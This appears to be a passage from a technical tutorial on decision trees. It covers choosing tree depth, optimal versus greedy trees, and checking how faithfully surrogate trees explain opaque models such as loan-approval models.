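The tree with 14 leaves accepts an applicant if the first two answers are favourable, refuses if both are unfavourable, and otherwise tests further answers until the outcome is settled. It agrees with the bank on 93.75% of applicants. A tree with a depth limit of 4 can have up to 16 leaves, but it can't exceed 81.25% agreement. A depth limit can therefore be an inefficient way to keep the text of the whole tree short. It is more useful for keeping each applicant's rule short, because some applicants in the 14-leaf tree need five conditions.

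Pruning evaluates a whole branch at once, which gives it an advantage over rules that stop the tree while it grows. The second level of the three-of-five tree removes no errors on its own, but it makes the third level possible, so pruning can keep it. The same holds for the exclusive-or pattern if the large tree contains it.

### Cross-validation

A tree's accuracy on its training data is a poor basis for choosing its size, because extra splits almost never lower it. Researchers usually use cross-validation instead. To choose among depth limits of 1 to 10, the bank could divide its 800 loans into five parts of 160. For each limit, it grows a tree on four parts and measures the tree's accuracy on the fifth, repeating this until it has tested on each part once. It averages the five results, picks the limit with the best average, and grows the final tree with that limit on all 800 loans. An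 unbiased estimate of the final tree's accuracy requires loans outside these 800.

A tree that is too shallow *underfits*, meaning it misses real patterns. Its accuracy is about equally low on the training data and on new cases. A tree that is too deep *overfits*, meaning it learns chance patterns in the training data. As depth increases, training accuracy keeps rising while accuracy on new cases levels off or falls.

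In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) fitted trees to five data sets of between 10,459 and 786,363 cases. Instead of CART, they used a method that searches for the most accurate tree at each depth. Average training accuracy rose from 80.08% at depth 4 to 81.00% at depth 7, but accuracy on new cases peaked at depth 3 for two of the data sets, depth 4 for another two and depth 5 for the last. These depths are small for such large data sets, perhaps partly because four of the five concern credit, card transactions or re-arrest, where even complicated models tend to gain little over simple ones.

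For CART, van der Linden and colleagues recommend using cross-validation to choose the penalty per leaf rather than the depth. On their data, choosing the depth gave larger trees, which were also clearly less accurate when they allowed depths of up to 20. To choose the penalty, they grow the full tree, find the values at which the pruned tree changes, and test one value from each interval between them. For the search methods in the next part of this section, accuracy did not differ significantly between tuning the depth, the number of splits, the penalty per leaf and the minimum leaf size, and all four were better than no tuning. Tuning the depth was much the fastest but gave larger trees than tuning the penalty or the number of splits.

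Researchers who want a small tree sometimes accept a slightly lower score. The R program rpart uses the largest penalty on tree size whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest, because a difference this small may be due to chance. Van der Linden and colleagues instead chose the penalty with the best score, because in their preliminary tests this gave better accuracy on new cases, although the trees were larger. If people are meant to read the tree, a smaller one may well be better.

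### Greedy and optimal trees at the same depth

Because CART is greedy, its tree may not be the best one that a depth limit allows. An *optimal tree* is one that a program has proved to be the best of its size, but only on the training data. The best tree usually means the one with the fewest errors. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) suggests thinking of an optimal tree as one grown by a program that looks ahead as many levels as the tree will have.

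The fastest programs treat the two sides of a split as separate problems. For a given first question, the best depth-4 tree consists of the best depth-3 tree for the cases on the left and the best depth-3 tree for those on the right. A program can therefore try every first question, solve both sides in the same way, and reuse the stored answer whenever the same group of cases comes up again. With *k* yes-or-no features, there are still up to (2*k*)^*d* groups to consider at depth *d*, which for 100 features is 40,000 at depth 2 and 1.6 billion at depth 4. The programs avoid most of them by discarding any question that provably can't beat the best tree found so far.

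Van der Linden and colleagues made the largest comparison of optimal trees with CART, on 109 two-class data sets. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5, and these differences were statistically significant. The researchers had reduced each numerical feature to ten thresholds to make the search manageable. When they used the original numbers on the 92 data sets that the program could finish, the gains were similar, at 1.2 points for depth 3 and 1.4 for depth 4, but no longer significant.

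Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees beat CART. Van der Linden and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to whether the researchers had limited CART's depth. Without a limit, CART was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large. The main advantage of optimal trees is therefore their smaller size, which matters to people who need a small tree.

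The gap averages one or two points, but Babbar and colleagues cite research in which it reached ten points on some data sets. They also prove that there are data on which CART-style growth with entropy does hardly better than chance while their own method is almost always right. An optimal search can't help, though, when no tree of the given depth fits the pattern. For the three-of-five rule, the figures in the earlier table are already the best possible.

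More data doesn't close the gap between CART and optimal trees. When van der Linden and colleagues generated cases from a true tree of depth 3, CART with a depth limit of 3 levelled off at 98% accuracy from about 1,000 cases onwards, and even a limit of 4 was not enough to recover the tree. Beyond a certain point, CART keeps making the same greedy splits however many cases are added. The optimal trees reached 100% with eight leaves, the true number, while CART without a limit needed eleven.

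An old objection to optimal trees is that a thorough search will find accidental patterns. Van der Linden and colleagues found that this happens on small data sets when the size of the tree isn't tuned, but that tuned optimal trees handled noise better than CART trees did. They also found that an optimal search should minimise errors directly. Counting errors works badly for CART, which scores one split at a time, but not for a search that considers whole trees.

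The main drawback of exact search is time. In Tu and Fan's tests, a leading exact program took a median of 7 seconds at depth 2 and 98 seconds at depth 3. At depth 4 it typically reached the ten-minute limit, and beyond that it returned no tree. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, put the practical limit for exact search on unreduced numerical features at depth 3 or 4. They also warn against stopping such a program early. The method they examined finishes the left side of each split before starting the right, so an interrupted run can leave a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. Their alternative starts with the greedy tree and tries increasingly large departures from it, so a reasonable tree is available at any time.

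Other researchers accept a small loss of accuracy for speed. Babbar and colleagues collected all the nearly optimal trees for several data sets and found that these trees tend to make the greedy choice more often near the leaves than near the top. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly only through the first levels, assuming that the lower levels are greedy, and then improves the lower levels separately. With a depth limit of 5 and a thorough search of the top two levels, SPLIT took about 10 seconds on bicycle rental records, compared with about 1,000 for a full search, and lost almost no accuracy. For ordinary CART, this suggests that the top split is the one most worth checking against alternatives.

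In *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025), optimal trees were more accurate than CART trees with the same depth limit, but they had more leaves, often close to the maximum. When CART was limited by number of leaves instead of depth, it needed just one more leaf to do better than the optimal trees. This fits the 14-leaf tree above. Being free to place a few splits anywhere in the tree can help as much as a perfect search within a fixed depth.

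### The accuracy of the worst leaf

Overall accuracy, like overall fidelity, is an average, so it can hide a leaf that is hardly better than guessing. This is a serious problem when people read each leaf as a rule, as the applicant in the first example would if she read that people with her income and debt default. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, propose judging a tree by its *leaf accuracy*, the accuracy of its least accurate leaf.

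In a tree trained on the COMPAS re-arrest data, one leaf predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior offences will reoffend within two years. This prediction was right for 66.8% of the training cases in that leaf but only 60% of new ones.

Nemecek and colleagues built trees that maximise leaf accuracy, with a depth limit of 4 and at least 50 training cases in each leaf. They used a general-purpose optimisation program that started from a CART tree and ran for eight hours. They compared the results with CART trees under the same limits on 23 data sets, each randomly split into training and test cases ten times. On the test cases, the worst leaf of their trees was more accurate than CART's by an average of 7 percentage points. The largest gain was on home-loan data, from 48.8% to 67.2%. CART's worst leaf was right less than half the time on ten of the 23 data sets.

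The improvement came with lower overall accuracy on the COMPAS data, where the new tree was right just under 65% of the time, compared with just under 67% for CART. Nemecek and colleagues make up the loss by fitting a separate opaque model inside each leaf, which brings the combined model's accuracy to within about one point of the best opaque models. But the shallow tree agreed with the combined model in only 62.3% of cases, so in the rest it doesn't explain the final prediction. After eight hours, the program was also still far from proving that their trees were optimal.

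They also compared CART with a depth limit of 4 to CART with a limit of 20. In both cases they chose the actual depth and the minimum leaf size by cross-validation and did not prune the trees. The shallower trees had a higher leaf accuracy, by about 21 points on data that included categories and 24 points on purely numerical data. Part of this gap arises because a deeper tree has many more leaves, often very small ones, and the worst of several hundred leaves will nearly always look worse than the worst of sixteen. The standard deviations, at 24 and 21 points, were about as large as the gaps, so the effect differed greatly between data sets.

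The shallower trees were also 1.7 and 1.6 points more accurate overall, but these trees had opaque models in their leaves. The gain reflects the larger number of training cases each leaf model gets in a shallow tree, and doesn't show that a depth-4 tree alone predicts better than a deeper one. A minimum leaf size would probably remove much of the difference in leaf accuracy without limiting depth, since it rules out tiny leaves directly.

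### The usual limits and the reasons for them

Depth limits of 3 to 5 are the most common in this literature, though R's surrogate function uses 2. Nemecek and colleagues use 4. Van der Linden and colleagues describe 4 as common in comparisons with optimal trees and test 3, 4 and 5. Babbar and colleagues use 5 in their main experiments and repeat them with 4 and 6.

Researchers limit tree depth for both practical and psychological reasons. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a depth-4 tree fits on a sheet of A4 paper and that deeper trees divide the data into parts too small for the models in their leaves. Researchers also cite computing time, though less often. Programs that find optimal trees slow down sharply at depths of 4 and 5, so these limits partly mark where comparisons with optimal trees become impractical.

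Trees are kept shallow partly because people can handle only so many conditions at once. Ramon and colleagues write that the complexity of extracted rules has to stay low if people are to understand them, but they don't derive a number from this. Nemecek and colleagues cite Jacob Feldman's (2000) research on how people learn concepts, and conclude that people can understand logical rules with a complexity of up to five to nine, depending on ability. Complexity here means the length of the shortest logical formula equivalent to the rule, which is usually the number of conditions in the rule.

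The range of five to nine conditions supports a depth limit of 4 less directly than it seems to, because it could apply either to the rule for one case or to the whole tree. If it applies to the rule for one case, the limit could be 5 or higher, although a tree of depth 9 may have 512 leaves, too many to be readable. If it applies to the whole tree, the limit has to be lower. The bank's depth-2 tree from the first example reduces to three conditions. It predicts that an applicant will repay if her debt is at most 5,000, or if her income is above 30,000 and her debt is at most 40,000. The best depth-3 tree for the three-of-five rule amounts to "at least two of these three", and its shortest formula has five conditions. A full depth-4 tree with fifteen different splits would usually need well over nine.

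A depth limit of 4 is therefore a compromise between two readings of the same finding, and the right limit depends on whether the reader has to follow one case or understand the whole model. Vidal and Ferry describe simplicity as a widely used practical proxy for transparency, and a depth limit is in turn a proxy for simplicity. Researchers who set a limit can at least report the tree's accuracy at one level less and one level more, so that readers can see how the limit affects accuracy on that data set.

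## Fitting a tree to the outputs of an opaque model

CART grows a surrogate tree in the same way as any other tree, but from the opaque model's outputs. Because the model gives an output for any input, a researcher can use invented cases as well as real ones. Suppose the bank's opaque model returns each applicant's probability of repaying, and the bank lends if that probability is at least 0.5. To describe the model with a tree, the bank would:

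1. Choose features that the tree's readers will understand.
2. Choose a set of inputs, which can be real applicants, invented ones or both.
3. Run the opaque model on every input and record its outputs.
4. Fit a tree to those outputs.
5. Measure how closely the tree matches the model on inputs that it was not fitted to.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for several depths and plot fidelity against depth.

### Features and inputs

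The tree can use different features from the model. If the model uses hundreds of variables from an applicant's bank statements, the bank can give the tree a few summaries, such as average monthly spending. Images require some substitution, because a split on the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a reader. LIME therefore divides a picture into patches, and a tree can split on whether a patch is visible. The model's inputs are copies of the picture with some patches hidden.

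The way a researcher hides patches of an image affects the fitted tree. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, used a photograph that a neural network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When they kept one patch and filled each of the others with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%. When they filled the others with black, the network's top prediction became Siberian husky, at 59%. Average colours can leave the outlines of objects visible. A tree fitted to the average-colour copies would make the hidden patches look unimportant, unlike a tree fitted to the blacked-out copies.

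For tabular data, the simplest inputs are real past cases. Invented ones can be impossible. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) generated new records by adding random noise to real census records with five numerical features. About 73% of the new records broke a physical constraint, usually because capital gains or losses were negative. For a person with no capital gains or losses, symmetric noise makes at least one of the two negative three times out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible cases.

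The choice of inputs can also affect fidelity. In another of Burger's tests, local linear surrogates were compared with the model on nearby real records. The average squared gap was 0.017 for surrogates fitted to LIME's generated cases and 0.006 for those fitted to resampled records. The two sets of inputs differed in several ways, so the test does not show what caused the result. Unusual inputs help a researcher who wants to know how the model would treat unusual applicants. Otherwise, they may lead the tree to use its few splits on behaviour that no real applicant will encounter.

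### Labels or probabilities

The bank can fit the tree to the model's decisions ("lend" or "refuse") or to the probabilities behind them. Suppose the model's output depends only on income:

| Income | Applicants | Model's probability of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | 200 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| 20,001 to 30,000 | 200 | 0.51 | Lend |
| Above 30,000 | 400 | 0.99 | Lend |

If the bank uses Gini impurity to fit the tree to the decisions, CART splits at 20,000. Both groups are then pure, so it stops. Raising the depth limit wouldn't change the tree, because outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 have been converted to the same label. Someone reading the tree can't tell that 200 of the successful applicants only just qualified.

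If the bank fits a regression tree to the probabilities, the best first split is at 30,000, which reduces the variance by 0.072, compared with 0.035 for a split at 20,000. With a depth limit of 1, the 400 applicants on the lower side share a leaf with an average probability of 0.455. This is below 0.5, so the tree predicts a refusal for 200 people the model would approve. With a depth limit of 2, the tree also splits at 20,000 and reproduces the model exactly. Fitting to probabilities therefore keeps more information but can use a split on a difference that changes no decision.

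Burger compared fitting to labels with fitting to probabilities, using logistic surrogates, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. The model was a neural network with two input features. The mean squared difference between its probabilities and the surrogate's was 0.0536 after fitting to labels and 0.0537 after fitting to probabilities, but the two fits also used different penalties on large weights, so the comparison was not clean. The result probably doesn't carry over to trees, because a logistic surrogate fitted to labels still gives a probability that rises gradually, whereas a leaf whose cases all have the same label can only give 0 or 1.

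### Fidelity scores and their baselines

The simplest fidelity score is plain agreement, and it needs a baseline. If the model refuses 90% of applicants, a tree with a single leaf that always predicts "refuse" already agrees with it 90% of the time. A larger tree with 93% agreement has removed only three of the ten points of disagreement. Burger expresses this kind of comparison as a skill score:

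skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the model) / (baseline's disagreement with the model)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse than the baseline. Burger measures disagreement by the squared gap between probabilities, but the formula works for decisions too. The tree with 93% agreement disagrees with the model on 7% of cases, compared with 10% for the baseline, so its skill is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3.

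F1 depends on which class counts as positive. For a surrogate, it equals

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where a hit is a case that both the tree and the model put in the positive class. Among 100 applicants of whom the model refuses 90, the single-leaf tree has 90 hits and 10 false alarms if "refuse" is the positive class, so its F1 is 180/190, or 0.947. If "lend" is the positive class, it has no hits and its F1 is 0. An F1 of 0.95 may therefore be excellent or may be what a tree with no splits would score.

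R² is the usual score when the surrogate predicts probabilities or other numbers. It is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's total squared error, measured against the model's outputs, to the total squared error from always predicting the average of those outputs. The baseline, a one-leaf tree that predicts this average, therefore scores 0.

The income example shows how much these scores can differ. The table compares trees with at most one split, treating the label tree's class shares, 0 and 1, as its probabilities.

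| Tree | Agreement | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf, predicting the average (0.72) | 75% | 0 |
| One split, fitted to decisions | 100% | −0.37 |
| One split, fitted to probabilities | 75% | 0.98 |

The third tree has a nearly perfect R², but it predicts decisions no better than a tree with no splits. The second tree gets every decision right, but its probabilities are less accurate than a constant prediction. A researcher has to choose the score that matches how readers will use the tree, and it is safer to report both.

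Plotting the score against depth shows what each extra level adds. The plot should cover every readable depth, because fidelity can stall and then rise again, as it would if the model had learned the three-of-five rule. A researcher who uses the plot to choose a depth needs fresh inputs to score the final tree. These are easy to get, because the model can label new inputs without waiting for true outcomes.

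### Creating cases for deep splits

The lowest splits of a deep tree are chosen using very few real cases. When fitting a surrogate, the researcher can generate more cases and label them with the opaque model. But a case helps to choose a deep split only if it satisfies every condition on the path to that split.

Breiman and Shang's born-again trees method generates cases from the whole distribution and, according to Bastani and colleagues, discards any that don't reach a given node. If one case in a thousand reaches it, getting 1,000 usable cases takes about a million attempts, so deep nodes still get too few cases.

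To choose a split for applicants with income above 30,000 and debt at most 40,000, Trepan generates cases by drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to those two conditions. The network then labels each case. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik had Trepan consider at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, before every split. Because Trepan draws each feature separately, it can combine values that never occur together in real people.

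Trepan also uses its splits where they matter most. It next expands the node with the highest value of

(share of cases that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node)

A node that receives 10% of cases and agrees with the network on half of them scores 0.05. A node that receives 40% of cases and agrees on 90% of them scores 0.04, so it comes later. A node becomes a leaf once further queries make it very likely that the network gives at least 95% of the cases there the same label.

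Trepan scores splits by Quinlan's gain ratio, a scaled version of information gain, rather than by Gini impurity. It can also combine several conditions into one split, such as "at least two of these three". The three-of-five rule, which needs 19 ordinary splits, could be a single Trepan split. Such a split is harder to read than an ordinary one, so Craven and Shavlik counted the conditions in each tree as well as the splits. In recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, Trepan's trees averaged 10 splits and 36 conditions. C4.5, learning directly from the data, produced trees with 155 splits of one condition each.

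Trepan's trees agreed with the networks on 95.9% of cases for congressional voting records, 92.4% for protein coding and 85.7% for promoters, another DNA task. They were also more accurate than C4.5's trees on all four data sets, including the heart data, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. A tree can therefore be more accurate when it is trained on a network's outputs than on the original data, perhaps because the network's labels are less noisy and it can label any number of examples.

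### Bastani's algorithm

Bastani and colleagues keep CART's Gini criterion and the idea of generating cases for each node. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Describe the training inputs as a *Gaussian mixture*, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a weight, and a centre and spread for every feature. Within a cloud, the features vary independently.
2. Start with a single leaf that predicts the model's most common answer.
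3. For each leaf, reduce the conditions on its path to one range per feature. "Debt above 5,000", "debt at most 60,000" and "debt at most 40,000" become "debt between 5,000 and 40,000".
4. Draw new cases inside those ranges. To do this, calculate how much of each cloud falls inside them, pick a cloud at random in proportion to its weight times this share, and draw each feature from the part of the cloud's bell curve that lies in range.
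5. Query the opaque model on the new cases and find the split with the largest drop in Gini impurity, multiplied by the share of all cases that reach the leaf.
6. Make the split at the leaf where this figure is largest. Repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size or no split reduces the impurity.

Step 4 wastes no cases, because every draw satisfies the conditions. The researchers drew 1,000 cases at a time to explain a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features and was trained on only 404 patients. They drew 200 at a time for a controller that uses four features to balance a pole on a cart.

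They also prove that, as the number of cases per node grows, the tree converges to the one that greedy search would build with unlimited cases from the mixture. This removes sampling error but not the limits of greedy search. In the earlier currency example, no first split helps, so with unlimited cases the algorithm would stop at a single leaf. The guarantee also depends on the mixture describing real inputs well. A bell curve can produce a negative debt, for example, unless a researcher adds "debt at least 0" to the ranges.

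Bastani and colleagues compared the fidelity of their trees with that of CART trees on twelve problems. Higher F1 and agreement and lower squared error indicate better fidelity.

| Data set | Opaque model | Score | Bastani and colleagues | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | Random forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
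| Skin disease | Neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | Random forest | Squared error | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Car fuel economy | Neural network | Squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Random forest | Squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | Neural network | Squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |
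| Driving a car up a hill | Controller | Agreement | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | Controller | Squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |

Their trees did better on all twelve problems, but by widely varying margins. The gain in F1 was 0.022 or less in four of the six classification problems. The largest gain, 0.082, was on the small prostate data set, where a handful of test patients could account for much of it. On the problems with numerical outputs, the squared error fell by between 8% and 66%. The scores are medians over 20 random divisions of the data, with no measure of spread or single-leaf baseline, so it is hard to judge how faithful either kind of tree is in absolute terms.

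On the diabetes and cart-pole problems, the researchers also varied the size of the tree. Their method beat both CART and born-again trees at every size, and they report that it greatly reduced overfitting in the larger trees. Their trees varied less from run to run than born-again trees. For a tree of depth 2 or 3 fitted to thousands of real cases, ordinary CART probably does nearly as well, since its nodes have enough data. Generating cases is more useful when real data are scarce or the tree is deeper.

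### Local trees

A local surrogate tree follows the same procedure with inputs close to one case. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree was designed for problems with several classes, where LIME fits a separate linear formula for each class. If LIME's formula for "tennis ball" gives 0.4, the reader can't tell whether another class has 0.5 or several classes share the remaining 0.6. LIMEtree fits one regression tree whose leaves each hold a probability for every class of interest. It minimises the squared error summed over those classes, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the case, and deepens the tree until the error falls below a level the user sets.

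A picture with *d* patches has 2^*d* possible copies, so a tree of depth *d* with one leaf per copy matches the network exactly on all of them. This takes eight leaves for three patches and 2,048 for the eleven patches of the dog photograph.

For smaller trees, LIMEtree guarantees only that each leaf's probabilities are exact for one copy, the one with the fewest hidden patches that reaches the leaf. It queries the network on that copy and stores the result in the leaf. Suppose a leaf of a three-patch tree requires patches 1 and 3 to be hidden and sets no condition on patch 2. Its probabilities will be exact for the copy that shows patch 2, but may be inaccurate for the copy that hides all three.

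*LIMETREE* (2025), the journal version, tested the method on images and tabular data. Its trees were more faithful than LIME's formulas at two thirds of the complexity, where complexity is depth divided by the maximum depth *d* for a tree and the share of non-zero weights for a formula. This measure favours trees, because with nine patches a tree at two thirds of the maximum depth has depth 6 and can have 64 leaves, whereas LIME gives nine weights for each class.

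Complete trees matched the networks perfectly on images but not on tabular data. For tabular data, the method turned each feature into a yes-or-no question, such as whether income was in the same band as that of the applicant being explained. Many applicants share the same answers, but the model may give them different predictions. The tree can instead split on the original numbers.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* also tested local trees on tabular data. It used R² on generated cases near each explained case to measure how closely they matched a neural network with four hidden layers. Ordinary regression trees scored higher than linear formulas on six of eight data sets, for example 0.89 against 0.30 on California house prices. The linear formulas scored higher on house prices in Ames, Iowa (0.87 against 0.51) and on diabetes progression (0.89 against 0.56). The trees' scores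 ranged from 0.40 to 0.89, so even near a single case they often missed much of the variation in the network's output.

Fidelity fell when the same researchers made the networks more complex by adding hidden layers. The linear formulas' R² was often below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers, and the trees' scores levelled off or fell after two or three. The rival trees with soft splits still scored much higher, but they are harder to read. A soft split sends each case partly left and partly right, so a case no longer follows one path that a reader can state as a rule.

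A surrogate's average fit over a neighbourhood can also look better than its fit at the centre. Burger fitted logistic surrogates around 50 points where a neural network was almost undecided between two classes. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell close to the point being explained. For those inputs, the average squared gap was 0.109 and the skill score was 0.26, compared with 0.054 and 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood. The 50 points were chosen to be difficult and the surrogates were not trees, but the same averaging would affect any local surrogate. A local tree therefore needs a separate score for the inputs nearest to the case being explained.

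### When no readable tree is faithful

Sometimes a tree's fidelity is still low at the greatest depth people can read. The researcher can then put a simple formula in each leaf, add up many tiny trees or, if the opaque model is itself made of trees, convert it exactly.

A surrogate tree can have a formula in each leaf instead of a constant. Suppose the opaque model's probability of repayment falls at a constant rate as debt rises, and falls faster for applicants under 25. An ordinary tree can only approximate these slopes in steps, but a tree with one split on age and a straight line in each leaf reproduces the model exactly. Loibl (2023), in *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*, compared four methods for building such trees, including GUIDE and SLIM. For each possible split, SLIM fits a formula to the data on each side, then keeps the split with the smallest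 total error. The formulas treat each feature's effect separately, so the splits have to account for any interaction between features.

The approach worked well when the effects differed between distinct groups, as in the age example, and SLIM and GUIDE gave the best results in those cases. When one feature's effect changed gradually with another, all four methods needed many leaves to match the model closely. For example, suppose the output is the product of two independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the tree cuts one of them into *k* equal intervals and fits the best formula in each, R² is 1 − 1/*k*². Four leaves give an R² of 0.94, and ten give 0.99. If the output also includes the product of two further features, reaching 0.99 with the same kind of cuts takes a hundred leaves.

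*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single tree with a series of *decision stumps*, which are trees with one split each. The AdaBoost algorithm fits a stump using Gini impurity, gives more weight to the cases that stump got wrong, fits the next stump, and so on. The stumps' votes are then added, each with a strength of log((1 − error)/error), where the error is the stump's weighted share of mistakes. A stump with an error of 20% has a vote of 1.39, one with 40% has 0.41, and one with 50% has 0. Users can add stumps and watch how fidelity changes.

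Five stumps with equal votes can reproduce the three-of-five rule, while a tree needs 20 leaves to do the same. But a sum of stumps gives each feature the same effect whatever the values of the others. It can't represent the stricter debt limit for young applicants as a separate rule, and it can't represent the currency pattern at all. Stumps and trees therefore fail on different models, and comparing their fidelity can suggest whether the opaque model mainly adds up separate effects or relies on interactions.

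A random forest gives the same answer to all inputs that fall between the same thresholds, so some single tree must reproduce it exactly. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, search for the smallest such tree. They take the term "born-again" from Breiman and Shang, but their tree matches the forest on every possible input, not just on a sample.

The method collects every threshold in the forest and uses them to divide the input space into cells. Four features with nine thresholds each give 10⁴ = 10,000 cells. If the forest gives the same answer throughout a block of neighbouring cells, the smallest tree for that block is a single leaf. Otherwise, the program tries every threshold that cuts the block in two and solves each part in turn, much as the optimal-tree programs described earlier do with groups of cases. This example has about nine million blocks, and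 the number rises rapidly with more features or thresholds.

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult as the search for the best possible tree, which CART avoids. Even checking that a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard. Their program nevertheless found provably smallest trees for many real data sets. The resulting tree's depth is at most the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, so ten trees of depth 3 might need a single tree of depth 30. This worst case occurs, but usually only in forests constructed to produce it. An exact tree describes the forest perfectly but may be too large to read.

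For larger forests, Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster method, which guarantees a tree that matches the forest exactly but may not be the smallest. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that these exact trees contain many regions that contribute little to classification. On the six data sets studied, pruning made the trees much simpler and did not seem to reduce prediction quality. A pruned tree is no longer an exact copy, so it needs a fidelity score like any other surrogate.

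## Checking whether the surrogate can be believed

A surrogate tree that agrees with its model on 95% of cases can still mislead. The other 5% may all involve the same kind of person, a second fit might produce a different tree, or the tree may use features that the model ignores. An operator can also deliberately produce a tree that makes the model look better than it is. A fidelity score does not reveal any of these problems, but a researcher who can run the model on new inputs can test for most of them.

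### Leaves and groups where the tree fails

Suppose the bank fits a depth-2 surrogate to its opaque model and tests it on 1,000 new applicants, scoring each leaf separately.

| Leaf | Applicants | Agreements with the model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to 30,000, debt up to 5,000 | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Income up to 30,000, debt above 5,000 | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Income above 30,000, debt up to 40,000 | 200 | 168 | 84% |
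| Income above 30,000, debt above 40,000 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Whole tree | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The applicant who earns 42,000 and owes 55,000 lands in the last leaf. The rule there matches the model's decisions for only 55% of the leaf's 100 applicants, barely better than a coin toss, although the tree's overall fidelity looks respectable. With so few applicants, the 55% could easily be off by ten points either way. The bank can get a more precise estimate by generating more applicants who meet the leaf's two conditions and running the model on them. It can then split the leaf again, or print the leaf's fidelity next to the rule.

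Leaf scores can miss groups whose members are spread over all the leaves, such as women or applicants under 25, so those groups need their own scores. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the fidelity of four explanation methods, some local and some global, by sex or race. The four data sets covered income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity gaps between groups reached 7%, and fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the overall average. Giving the groups more equal weight while fitting the explanations narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

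They also proved a result that is useful for judging a model's fairness from a surrogate. A group's average signed error is the tree's approval rate for that group minus the model's. If unfairness is measured as the difference between two groups' approval rates, the tree misstates the model's unfairness by exactly the difference between the two groups' signed errors.

Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the tree approves 55% and 50%. The tree's signed errors are −5 points for men and +10 for women, a difference of 15 points, so the tree shows a gap of 5 points where the model has one of 20. The tree can misstate the gap even when its fidelity is equal in both groups. If it disagreed with the same model on 10% of men, always by refusing them, and on 10% of women, always by approving them, its fidelity would be 90% for each sex, but it would approve 50% of each and miss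 the 20-point gap entirely.

### Trees that change from one fit to the next

When two candidate splits are almost equally good, a handful of cases can decide which one CART picks. A different split at the top changes the groups that every later split divides, so the rest of the tree can change too. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, distinguish a tree that replaces the model from one meant to tell people something about it. The first is a reasonable account of how its own predictions are made, even if chance settled part of its shape. The second should come out the same when it is fitted again.

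One test is to refit the tree many times and see how much it changes. The bank can keep its model and draw new inputs for it to label, which shows how much the tree depends on the particular inputs. Or it can resample its 800 past loans, retrain the model and fit a tree to the new version. The second test is stricter because the model may also change.

*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) suggests recording how often each feature is chosen for a given split across refits, and how much its threshold varies. If income takes the top split in 96 of 100 refits, with thresholds between 29,000 and 31,000, a reader can rely on that split. If income takes it 55 times and debt 45 times, the bank should probably show people both trees.

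Bastani and colleagues measured stability by extracting ten trees for the diabetes problem and comparing every pair, counting the share of nodes in matching positions that had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 generated cases per node, the share was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000, it was 0.67 and 0.25. Even in the best result, about a third of the nodes differed between two typical trees. Their main diabetes trees, with 1,000 cases per node, were probably even less stable.

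This measure treats a mismatch at the top of the tree like one at the bottom, although people read the top first. It also compares nodes by position, so trees that make identical predictions can have no matching nodes, as with the two trees for the elves and ogres, where one starts with salary and the other with species. Researchers should therefore also report how often the refitted trees make the same predictions. If the predictions agree but the nodes don't, refitting changes the tree's explanation without changing what it predicts.

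Zhou and colleagues try to prevent instability while growing the tree. They also use Gini impurity. For each rival to the best split, they estimate the probability that a fresh batch of generated cases would put the rival ahead, and they add these probabilities up. If the total is above a chosen limit, they generate more cases. The new sample size is

new size = old size × (*z* for the limit / *z* for the current total)²

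where *z* is the number of standard errors that corresponds to a probability. For a limit of 5% and a current total of 20%, the values are 1.64 and 0.84, so the program needs about 3.8 times as many cases.

When two splits are nearly tied, the number of generated cases needed to choose between them becomes very large, so the program stops at a cap and picks the split that is ahead. Because this happened in their experiments, Zhou and colleagues suspect that many surrogate trees depend more on the particular cases generated than on the model.

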